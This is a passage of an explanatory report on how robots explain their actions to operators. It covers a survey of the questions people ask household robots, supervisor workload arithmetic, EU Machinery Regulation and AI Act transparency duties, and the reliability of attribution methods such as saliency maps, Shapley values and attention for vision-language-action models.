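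People within one group also differ. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026), in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, argue that a single style of explanation cannot suit everyone who meets a robot. A picture that helps a child may be useless to a blind person, and a detailed account may not help someone already under heavy mental load. They support this with earlier research and the example of an imagined care robot, but ran no experiment of their own.

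### What people ask household robots

The frameworks start from what people ought to know, whereas Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer*, collected the questions people want to ask. They recruited 100 people online and showed each a random selection from 15 short videos of robots doing housework, such as folding clothes or cooking shrimp, and seven written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. The participants wrote down questions they would want the robot to answer and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.

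After removing unclear entries and commands phrased as questions, the researchers had 1,893 questions. One researcher sorted them into 12 categories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79% of them.

| Category | Share of questions | What people wanted to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Execution details | 21.4% | What the robot did, with which objects and how |
| Abilities | 12.6% | What else it can do, or whether it can do the task differently |
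| Assessment of the task | 10.7% | Whether it went well and how hard it was |
| Why | 9.8% | Reasons for an action, a failure or a choice |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | What is there and in what condition |
| Time | 6.5% | How long, when and how often |
| How did you know | 6.4% | Where its knowledge comes from |
| Mental state | 6.2% | What it believes, likes or feels |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | What it would do if something went wrong |
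| How did you decide | 5.4% | How it arrived at a choice |
| Future actions | 4.3% | What it will do next or still needs to do |
| Technical details | 2.7% | How it works and who controls it |

Fewer than one question in ten was a "why" question, although participants were asked for questions that would make the robot explain itself. According to Wachowiak and colleagues, most research on explainable robots concentrates on "why" questions. Questions about the robot's abilities, potential problems and future actions, the three categories closest to prediction, make up 23%. Some "why" questions were also about the future. One participant asked why the robot had put the tools where it did, in order to find them next time.

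The preference for prediction is clearer in the ratings. Participants rated questions about potential problems as the most important, with an average of 4.01 after adjustment for differences between participants and between scenarios. "Why" questions averaged 3.58, and only questions about the robot's mental state scored lower, at 3.53. People therefore wanted answers to questions in every category, and potential problems led by a moderate margin.

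These participants were not operators. Only four had ever programmed a robot, and none had to decide whether to restart one. The videos showed robots completing their tasks, and only a few of the written reports described failures, so participants had little reason to ask about breakdowns. The 24 who reported more experience with robots may be a somewhat better guide. Their share of questions about potential problems was 4.6 percentage points higher than the others', and they asked about execution details 15.7% of the time, compared with 23.3% for the others.

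Plain factual questions also matter. Execution details made up 36% of the questions about written reports but only 16% of those about videos, where people could see what the robot did. A supervisor who returns after a shift is like someone reading a report. If the robot recorded how hard it gripped each cup, the supervisor can look up the number. If it did not, a language model asked to answer for the robot may make something up, Wachowiak and colleagues warn.

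### Ten arms and two minutes

Suppose one remote supervisor looks after ten robot arms, and each arm raises three alerts an hour. The supervisor then gets 30 alerts an hour and has two minutes for each. If an explanation takes 90 seconds to read, the supervisor has 30 seconds left to check the camera image, decide and act.

Researchers use a quantity called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can handle:

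N = T/I + 1,

where T is how long a robot can run before it needs attention and I is how long the person then spends on it. With T = 18 minutes and I = 2 minutes, N is exactly 10. If the 90 seconds of reading come on top of the two minutes, I rises to 3.5 minutes and N falls to about six, so the company would need a second supervisor for the other four arms.

Even ten is optimistic, because alerts do not arrive neatly every two minutes. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals, an alert waits on average

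W = ρs / (2(1 − ρ)),

where s is the time the supervisor spends on each alert and ρ is the share of the hour that all the alerts take up. If each alert takes only 90 seconds, ρ is 0.75 and the average wait is 2.25 minutes. As s approaches two minutes, ρ approaches 1 and the wait grows without limit. With ten real arms the queue would stop growing once all of them were waiting, which would hardly please the company.

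Operators can also cause waiting. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated one person supervising several drones. When they included waiting times, the number of drones they predicted one person could handle fell by up to 67%, mainly because of delays from lost situation awareness. Even in a highly automated system where the person stepped in only for exceptions, such delays reduced capacity by 36%. These percentages may not apply to canteen arms, but an operator reading about arm 3 also cannot watch arm 7.

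Computing an explanation takes time too. In a hospital example by McDermid and colleagues, charts of how much each input mattered took one to two minutes to produce on a modest computer. Faster hardware would shorten that time, but not the time an operator needs to read the charts.

The National Academies distinguish real-time displays from retrospective explanations of the reasons for an action. They expect people under time pressure to rely mainly on the display, and expect explanations mostly to improve people's understanding for later occasions. Some researchers think people in demanding situations will be too busy even for the display, and would move the information into training and briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. The National Academies consider the best timing an open question that may depend on the task.

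A long explanation can still save time if somebody reads it after the shift. Ten arms raise 240 alerts in eight hours. If the same dark tile causes 60 of them, spending 90 seconds on an explanation that leads somebody to cover the tile would save the supervisor up to two hours the next day.

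## What laws and standards require operators to be told

European law will soon require robot manufacturers to answer some of the canteen operator's questions. They will have to describe what a robot is for and which risks remain, and some will have to make the robot communicate what it is about to do and why. How much an operator learns will depend on what "self-evolving" means and on AI requirements for machinery that the European Commission has not yet written.

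The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 (14 January in the version first printed) and replaces a 2006 directive. It places design duties on manufacturers and uses "operator" to mean anyone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. It exempts household appliances for domestic use, but it is unclear whether a humanoid robot that folds towels at home counts as one.

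### Planned actions, records and instructions

Annex III of the regulation lists the health and safety requirements for machines. The closest it comes to requiring an explanation is in point 1.1.6, on ergonomics. The duty applies to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must design such a machine to tell operators its plans in a way they can understand, for example "what it is going to do and why".

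This duty is demanding for a VLA that outputs only motor commands, but the message only has to be comprehensible. A canteen arm that announces "Taking the cup to the shelf because it is clean" would satisfy the wording even if the policy also takes dirty cups there. The duty also covers only planned actions, which excludes accidents such as dropping a cup.

Point 1.2.1, on control systems, requires manufacturers of machines with self-evolving behaviour to make it possible to record data on how the safety software reaches its decisions and to keep the data for a year. The data are "exclusively" for showing a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine meets Annex III. An operator who wants to know why the arm did not stop for a colleague has no right under this point to see the data. The requirement also covers only safety functions, so it would apply to a network that detects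 people but probably not to the policy that grips the cups.

Manufacturers must also take particular care that nothing a machine is holding falls, so if the canteen arm drops a glass, that counts as a failure of the arm, whatever the cause. Point 1.1.9 requires a machine to be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. An operator whose arm was retrained over the weekend could probably see on Monday that the software had changed, but not what the arm would now do differently.

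Under point 1.7.4, the instructions for use must cover the intended use, known kinds of misuse, the remaining risks, any training that operators need, and what to do after an accident or breakdown. An operator can learn something from this about where the robot works and how it fails. However, the European Union does not require a success rate or a description of the situations in the training data, so the canteen may not learn how often the arm breaks a glass. By contrast, if the sound level at a workstation exceeds 70 decibels, the manufacturer must state the level, its uncertainty and how the machine was running during the measurement.

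Point 3.2.4 requires more information for people who remotely supervise autonomous mobile machines. They must receive a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alerts about dangerous situations that are "present or impending". An alert about an impending danger is a prediction, which is what operators mostly need. Point 3.2.4 would apply to a robot that drives around a warehouse, but not to an arm bolted to the floor. For all machines, point 1.7.1.1 prohibits giving operators so much information that it overloads them, which matters to somebody who looks after ten arms.

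### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

Many robot policies stop learning before they reach the customer, and their weights change only when somebody installs new ones. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and people disagree about whether the term applies to these policies.

Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, thinks a frozen VLA counts as self-evolving because its behaviour came from learning, regardless of when the learning took place. Parts of the regulation's preamble support this. Recital 54 justifies stricter checks for self-evolving systems by their opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data, and a frozen VLA can have all four. Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network may meet the first condition, but nobody programmed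 it in the usual sense.

The narrower reading seems to fit the wording better, although the broader one seems to fit the reasons given for the text better. Annex I refers to systems with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats these as two separate properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". Annex III also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen model's behaviour does not evolve after the sale.

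The duties to announce planned actions and to record safety decisions apply only to machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic. On the narrow reading, a manufacturer could avoid both duties by freezing the weights, even though freezing them does not make the 40 cm policy from the mug example any easier to predict.

The answer also affects who checks the machine. Self-evolving systems that perform safety functions need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limit this assessment to the embedded system, so a notified body would examine the person detector and not the rest of the arm. Devices that detect people are also on a second list. Manufacturers may certify products on that list themselves only if they fully apply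 harmonised standards (official European technical standards) that cover all the relevant requirements. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), participants were concerned that existing standards covered AI only partly. Even a frozen person detector may therefore need outside assessment for now.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) finds Annex I clear enough and opposes an industry request to postpone these assessments. Official guidance has not settled the matter. The Commission's expert group endorsed the first four chapters of a guide to the regulation on 5 November 2026, but these cover topics such as seat belts and power lines. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the drafting group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.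 The official guide will not be binding in any case, so a court may eventually have to decide.

### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to AI of all kinds, but its heaviest duties concern systems it classifies as high-risk. These are systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and the evaluation of workers, and some AI in regulated products. Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself. The outcome of the dispute over frozen models can therefore also determine whether a robot's AI is high-risk.

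The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. In the canteen, that would usually be the catering company, not the person at the screen.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | Provider | Tell the deployer the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that lower the accuracy or create risks |
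| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and inform workers before using it at work |
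| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in certain decisions about a person, and the main elements of the decision |

Article 13 comes closer than the Machinery Regulation to covering what an operator needs to know before use, because it includes accuracy and the conditions that affect it. If tests showed that the canteen arm breaks more glasses in low light, the provider would have to disclose this. But a provider can only disclose what it knows or could foresee, and it might never have tested the arm over a dark tile. Article 13 also requires the provider to describe, "where applicable", any functions that help to explain the output, but it does not require anyone to build such a function.

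Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only to people affected by a decision that a deployer takes on the basis of a system listed in Annex III, excluding systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the catering company dismissed an operator because an AI system rated her as slow at clearing alerts, she could ask what part the rating played. She would have no such right if the arm broke a glass on her foot, because nobody would have taken a decision about her and the arm is not listed in Annex III.

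### What the Digital Omnibus changed for robots

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published on 24 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. It also largely removed machinery from the Act. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note by a German body for safety standards, describes the machinery change as long contentious and presented at short notice. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament had wanted to do the same for all the product laws, but the final text does so only for machinery.

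Only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in a machine. They cover classification, tests under real conditions, changes to other laws, transitional rules and reviews, and none of them requires operators to be told anything about the robot. Articles 13, 14 and 26 no longer apply directly to such a robot.

In their place, the Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. The requirements must reflect Section 2 of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems (which includes Articles 13 and 14) and the Act's articles on quality management, providers' logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. No draft had appeared by early December 2026. Parliament and the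 Council have two months to object and can extend this by another two, so the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline.

Several duties do reach robots without the delegated act:

- From 20 January 2027, manufacturers must meet the existing requirements of the Machinery Regulation, including the one on planned actions if the robot counts as self-evolving.
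- If the robot's AI is not high-risk, the general duties of the AI Act still apply. Under Article 4, for example, providers and deployers must support the AI literacy of their staff, though they no longer have to ensure a particular level.
- If an employer uses AI to evaluate the people who work with the robot, that system falls under Annex III of the AI Act. Articles 13, 14 and 26 then apply to it from December 2027, and Article 86 will probably have little practical effect before then.

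Read literally, the new text therefore exempts high-risk AI in machines even from the literacy duty, which is odd because the duty still applies to robots with less dangerous AI.

The European Union also revised the definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, and a recital excludes AI that serves only automation or convenience. A policy for carrying cups would therefore not perform a safety function, but it could still be a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. That is easier to argue for a humanoid lifting metal brackets than for an arm carrying plastic cups.

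### For and against the machinery exemption

Supporters of the exemption argue that manufacturers should not have to follow two overlapping sets of rules for one machine. Manufacturers already must assess the machine's risks under the Machinery Regulation, and a braking distance or a guard can matter as much as the network's accuracy. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes the aim as removing overlap while ensuring an equivalent level of health and safety. Parliament adopted the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

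Separate assessments were perhaps less of a burden than this suggests. In a sheet endorsed in November 2025, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery had already concluded that a notified body for machinery could also check the AI Act's requirements without full approval under that act. The better argument for a single set of requirements is probably that it makes the software and the moving parts easier to consider together.

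Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that machinery will not have AI-specific safeguards until August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on technical standards written for the AI Act, but a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. When a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise the person and does not brake. No warning explains the failure, and the driver and safety representative have no record from which to find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

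The exemption causes only part of this wait. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for other products to the same day, so operators lose no time on Articles 13 and 14 if the delegated act is ready by then. The loss of Article 26 is more serious, because the delegated act does not have to reflect it and the Machinery Regulation mainly covers how manufacturers design and sell machines. The forklift driver's employer would therefore have no duty under either law to keep the logs or to assign a competent person to oversee the AI. A 2009 directive on work equipment partly fills this gap by requiring employers to inform workers about the conditions of use and foreseeable abnormal situations.

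Even Article 26 would not have given the driver a right to read the logs. The Commission could improve on the old rules by giving operators access to the safety records that point 1.2.1 now reserves for authorities.

### Standards for transparency and stopping

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines transparency in a way that an assessor can test. A system receives a separate score from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The table gives the levels for users in simplified form, with invented examples from the canteen.

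| Level | What users get | In the canteen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | The arm arrives without a manual |
| 1 | Information on how the system works, with example situations | A manual describes a normal shift |
| 2 | Interactive training material | The operator practises on a simulated arm |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system has just done | The operator presses "Why?" after a drop |
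| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation | The operator asks about a taller glass |
| 5 | A continuous explanation adapted to the user | The messages get shorter when alerts pile up |

Suppose the arm comes with a manual, a simulator and a "Why?" button that produces "The cup slipped." The arm could score 3 for users and, if it keeps no recordings, 0 for accident investigators. Level 4 would be much more useful to the operator because it concerns conditions that have not yet occurred. The standard does not prescribe a level for canteen arms, but a buyer could require one in the contract.

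ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. Manufacturers must supply measured stopping times and distances, so an operator can know how far the robot's hand travels after someone presses the stop button. Neither part requires an explanation of why a robot acts as it does.

A stop is harder to define for a humanoid. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial robots that actively balance on legs or wheels, and cutting the power may make them fall over. The European Union normally requires a machine's energy supply to be off after a stop, but allows a monitored stop with the power on where the operation needs it. The operator of a humanoid therefore needs to know whether the stop button makes it stand still or collapse, and how far away to keep people.

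### Which rules require a faithful reason?

| Rule | Does it require a reason? | What else must people receive or keep? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.1.6 | Yes, a comprehensible one for planned actions | The planned action itself |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1 | No | Safety records, for authorities |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.7.4 | No | Intended use and remaining risks |
| AI Act, Article 13 | No, only a description of any explanation function | Accuracy and known limits |
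| AI Act, Article 14 | No, but people must be able to interpret the output correctly | Means to override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | No | Logs and notice to workers |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, a clear and meaningful one | The main elements of the decision |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Yes, from level 3 for users | A manual or training at lower levels |
| ISO 10218:2025 | No | Stopping times and distances |

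Article 14 and IEEE 7001 come closest to requiring faithfulness. An operator can't interpret an action correctly from a false explanation, so a provider that supplied misleading explanations would arguably breach Article 14. IEEE 7001 defines transparency as the transfer of honest information that is relevant to the causes of an action. By that definition, the explanation "The cup slipped" fails if the dark tile made the gripper open. To detect this failure, an assessor would have to cover the tile and run the arm again, not just press the "Why?" button and check that a short explanation appears.

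An authority could try to read the same demand into point 1.1.6, since a false explanation hardly tells an operator why the robot will act. But manufacturers would have a defence. The requirements of Annex III are mandatory, but if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the machine only has to come as close to it as possible. An authority could therefore only demand explanations as faithful as the available methods can produce.

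## Highlighting the inputs that mattered

Suppose the canteen arm's screen shows the camera image from the moment the gripper opened, with the dark floor tile coloured red. This picture is an attribution, which means that a program has given each part of the input a score meant to measure how much it mattered to the output. The operator now has a possible cause to investigate, which "The cup slipped" did not provide. But there are several ways to compute these scores, and the meaning of a red tile depends on the method. With some methods, the operator cannot tell from the scores whether the arm would act differently if somebody covered the tile.

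### How programs compute the scores

The score that takes the least computation is a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. For the mug policies π(o) = w·m + (1 − w)·40, the gradient with respect to the mug's position m is w. A policy that follows the mug scores 1 and a policy that ignores it scores 0, although both match all 50 recordings. The gradient works well here because these policies are straight lines, so it is the same at every mug position. In a real network, it may change when the mug moves one centimetre. The inputs to a real network are also pixels, so the gradient measures the effect of making one pixel slightly brighter, whereas moving a mug changes many pixels at once.

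Masking makes a larger change. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Sam Greydanus and colleagues blurred one spot of a video game's screen at a time and ran the game-playing network again:

o′ = (1 − M)·o + M·blur(o)

S = ½ ‖π(o) − π(o′)‖²

M is 1 at the centre of the spot and falls towards 0 around it, so o′ is the original picture with one blurred spot. The score S is half the squared change in the output. If a policy sends the hand to 40 cm with the original picture and to 20 cm with the mug blurred, the mug's score is ½·20² = 200. For the policy that always goes to 40 cm, every spot scores 0. Masking tests how the policy actually responds, but it uses pictures unlike any in the training data, and a black patch might give a different score from a blur.

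*Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts masking to the VLA π0.5. The method blurs a random selection of image patches, records the squared change in the action, and repeats this 100 times. Each patch's score is roughly the average change over the runs that blurred it. One map of these scores took 5.18 seconds, long enough for the model to compute about 65 actions, so the paper recommends the method for analysis after the robot has acted.

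Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose a robot's average speed is 0.5 m/s. It averages 0.2 m/s when a person is 1 m away and 0.4 m/s when it carries a glass, and it stops when both are true. If a program adds the person first, the person accounts for −0.3 m/s and the glass for the remaining −0.2. If it adds the glass first, the glass accounts for −0.1 and the person for −0.4. Each input's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, which is −0.35 for the person and −0.15 for the glass.

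These scores add up to −0.5, the difference between the robot's current speed and its average speed. This property is called completeness:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φⱼ is the score of input j, f(x) is the output for the current inputs, and E[f(X)] is the average output over a baseline, such as the training data. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the current one, is also complete. An image with 256 patches has far too many patch orders to try them all, so programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders.

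Most VLAs also score the parts of an image as a by-product of computing a movement. They are transformers, which divide the image into patches and give each patch a weight, called attention, when combining information from them. The weights add up to 1, and a program can overlay them on the camera image with almost no extra computation. A patch with a high weight contributed a lot to the combined information, but the movement may not depend on that contribution.

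Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, therefore combine attention with gradients. They multiply each weight A by G, the rate at which the size of the model's action output changes with that weight, and keep only positive products:

Γ = max(0, G·A)

Since G concerns the size of the output, a patch that changes only the output's direction could score zero. The maps also look more precise than they are. In Evo-1, the small VLA that Agrawal and colleagues studied, the program smooths a grid of only 16 × 16 patches per camera image into a continuous heatmap.

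### Early checks on image classifiers and games

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when its weights are randomised. Maps made from plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed much the same until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. The guided backpropagation maps mostly traced the edges of objects, which can look convincing because people expect a bird detector to use the outline of the bird.

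Researchers have since used this check widely, including on robot models. Passing it does not prove much, because uninformative maps can easily score well on it, as Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen tested the conclusions that people draw from maps, using versions of Atari games in which they could change the scene. In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through it. Maps of trained networks were bright around the tunnel, which people took as a sign that the networks had learned to aim for tunnels. When Atrey and her colleagues moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways and computed the maps again, the bright area did not reliably follow the tunnel. They concluded that such maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which then need to be tested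 with experiments.

### Two robots with the same score

The trouble with completeness shows up even with a single input. Suppose a robot's speed depends only on its distance d from the nearest person, and all distances from 0 to 5 m are equally common in the baseline. Here are two policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed in m/s | 0.2·d | 0.4 − 0.2·d up to 2 m, 0.7 beyond |
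| Average speed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Speed at 1 m | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score for distance at 1 m | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Speed at 0.5 m | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With only one input, completeness requires the score to be 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. An operator might read this score as "the robot slows down because a person is close". If the person takes another half step towards the robot, policy A halves the robot's speed and policy B increases it by 50%.

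Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose somebody wants to use the scores to tell robots that slow down from robots that speed up as a person approaches. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct verdict for any robot that speeds up, and the specificity the lowest for any robot that slows down. Then, for every possible rule that uses only the scores,

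specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both. The theorem has two assumptions:

- The input can take a continuous range of values around the current one, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviours in question within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally satisfy this.

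The proof works because behaviour far from the current situation can shift the score to any value. In the example, policy B's speed of 0.7 m/s beyond 2 m raises its average to match policy A's.

The theorem is about guarantees, so Shapley values can still help with some robots. For example, someone who knows that the policy is a straight line can read its direction from them. The theorem does not cover gradients, masking or attention. At 1 m the gradient is +0.2 for policy A and −0.2 for policy B, which tells them apart, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are reliable for small enough changes. For larger changes they can fail badly. Extending policy B's gradient from 1 m would predict that the robot stands still at 2 m and stays slow beyond it, when it actually moves at 0.7 m/s.

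Explanation methods might work better on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the methods could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two related methods sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. A robot's camera input is more like the images than the tables, although these networks classified small pictures and did not control anything.

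Their remedy is to change the input and run the model again, many times. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 runs to find out whether a model responds to any of ten pixels, with at least 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. At π0.5's speed of 0.079 seconds per run, that is 26 minutes. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody can check a whole camera image this way. But the operator with the two robots has only one input to vary, and could put a dummy half a metre away and measure the speed.

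### A robot model that failed in simulation

Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025), in *Beyond performance*, used maps to look for the cause of a failure. The researchers, from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, wanted to adapt Octo, an openly available model trained on real robot recordings, for industrial use. They began in simulation with easy tasks such as "Touch the red object", where the arm only had to come within 6 cm of the object. Neither the small nor the larger version of Octo solved any of these tasks.

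They then kept most of Octo fixed and trained a new final part to produce the movements, but about 50 set-ups failed too. When they gave this final part the target's true position instead of Octo's output, it succeeded 100% of the time. The training procedure therefore worked, and the problem had to be in Octo's output.

To find it, Kube and colleagues modified Grad-CAM, a method that weights the internal feature maps of an image network by their gradients. The original explains why a classifier chose a class, such as "cat". Octo has no classes, so they added up all the numbers that its main network passes on, calling the sum s, and calculated

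αₖ = average of ∂s/∂Aₖ over all positions

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map. When they randomised the main network's weights, as Adebayo had done, most maps went blank and the rest showed noise.

The two versions of Octo had failed in the same way, but their maps differed. In the larger version, the part that first processes the image highlighted almost random areas of the simulated scene. The smaller version highlighted the objects and the gripper, but its map didn't change when the instruction named a different object. Kube and colleagues inferred that the larger model was overfitted to real images, while the smaller one had lost the connection between words and objects.

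These hypotheses are useful because they suggest different repairs, but Kube and colleagues did not test them. The calculation can also be misleading, since a region that raises one of the numbers in s and lowers another by the same amount gets a score of zero. Even a correct map of s doesn't establish what moves the arm, because s describes an intermediate result.

### Tests on vision-language-action models

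Papers on new robot models often include attention maps as evidence that the model works for the right reasons. *WorldGuide* (2026), for example, shows attention weights concentrated on the objects and contact points that matter for the task, and presents this as an explanation of why its model copes with new scenes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested whether attention on the right object means that the arm will go there. They swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six VLAs almost always went to the place where the object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. Its attention from the object's name did follow the object to its new place. After one wine bottle moved, the bottle's share of this attention rose from 0% to 30%. An operator looking at the attention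 map would see the bottle light up and probably expect the arm to go there, but in most trials the arm went to the old place.

They then blocked one of the routes inside the network through which the instruction affects the movement. By a stricter count, the arm reached the moved object in 64 of 200 trials, up from 29. Attention to the object from the part that produces the movements hardly changed. Two versions of a policy can therefore have similar attention to an object even though one reaches for it about twice as often as the other.

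*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared attention with masking. In OpenVLA, the image patch with the most attention was on the robot or an object relevant to the task 96% of the time, compared with 63% in π0.5. Yet both models often kept doing the familiar task when the instruction named a different object. Masking gave more specific results. Painting over the target object with background lowered π0.5's success rate by 76 percentage points on average and OpenVLA's by 48. Hiding the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's by 69 points, so this model apparently depends more on seeing its own arm than on seeing the target. An operator could act on this by keeping the camera's view of the arm clear.

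Masking can also test the maps. If a map is faithful, hiding its highest-scoring patches should make the robot fail, and keeping only those patches should still let it succeed. Agrawal and colleagues ran both tests with Evo-1 on LIBERO and on Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, using attention from the network's early layers.

| Test | Random patches | Attention alone | Attention with gradients |
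| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-World, top 10% hidden | 65.8 | 35.4 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept | 12.6 | 22.8 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, top 10% hidden | 84.5 | 41.5 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept | 4.8 | 56.0 | 37.0 |

Both kinds of map clearly beat random patches, so they contain information about what the policy needs. But the gradients help on Meta-World and hurt on LIBERO, at least when few patches are hidden or kept. This happens even though Agrawal and colleagues tuned the settings of their own method on both benchmarks and did not tune those of the attention maps. A company that buys a robot could not tell from these results which map would be more faithful in its own building.

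Individual maps from the better-informed method can still be puzzling. When the instruction was to put a bowl on a plate, the map at first highlighted mostly a bottle. In several LIBERO scenes it highlighted an empty corner of the image. Agrawal and colleagues think the network uses such patches to store information about the whole scene, as other researchers have found in similar image networks, but they have not tested this here. If they are right, the network relies on what it stores at that position and hardly at all on the corner's pixels, so an operator who covered the corner would not be changing what matters to the network's output.

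### Using a highlight as a lead

Attributions are most useful for narrowing down what to test. Greydanus and colleagues gave some of their game-playing networks a hint, a few pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert's next move. These networks played well, so their scores did not reveal the problem, but the attribution maps highlighted the hint. A developer who sees this can tell that something is wrong and remove the pixels to confirm it. In a warehouse, the equivalent might be a highlight on a timestamp in the camera image.

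Misplaced highlights are also associated with failure. *DTP* (2026) measured how much attention three VLAs gave to irrelevant parts of the image, and found more of it in failed attempts than in successful ones for all three. *Embodied Interpretability* reports a similar result for masking scores. Across 41 tasks, π0.5 tended to succeed less often on those where a larger share of its highest-scoring patches lay on the background (a correlation of −0.77). The masking scores also tracked changes in the robot's actions better than attention did. However, some of the 41 tasks were new to the model, and unfamiliarity could cause both the failures and the stray highlights. The correlation also concerns whole tasks, so it can help a developer decide which tasks need more training data, but an operator can't use it to predict whether the next grasp will hold.

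*OGAM* (2026) tries to use attention while the robot is running. It calculates each object's share of the gradient-weighted attention. If a patch holds 20% of the attention and a cup covers half of that patch, the cup gets 10%. It then tracks whether the object named in the instruction has the largest share. This could catch an arm that is about to pick up the wrong thing. It might miss a case like the wine bottle, where attention moved to the right object but the arm did not, although *Seeing Is Not Reaching* measured attention differently.

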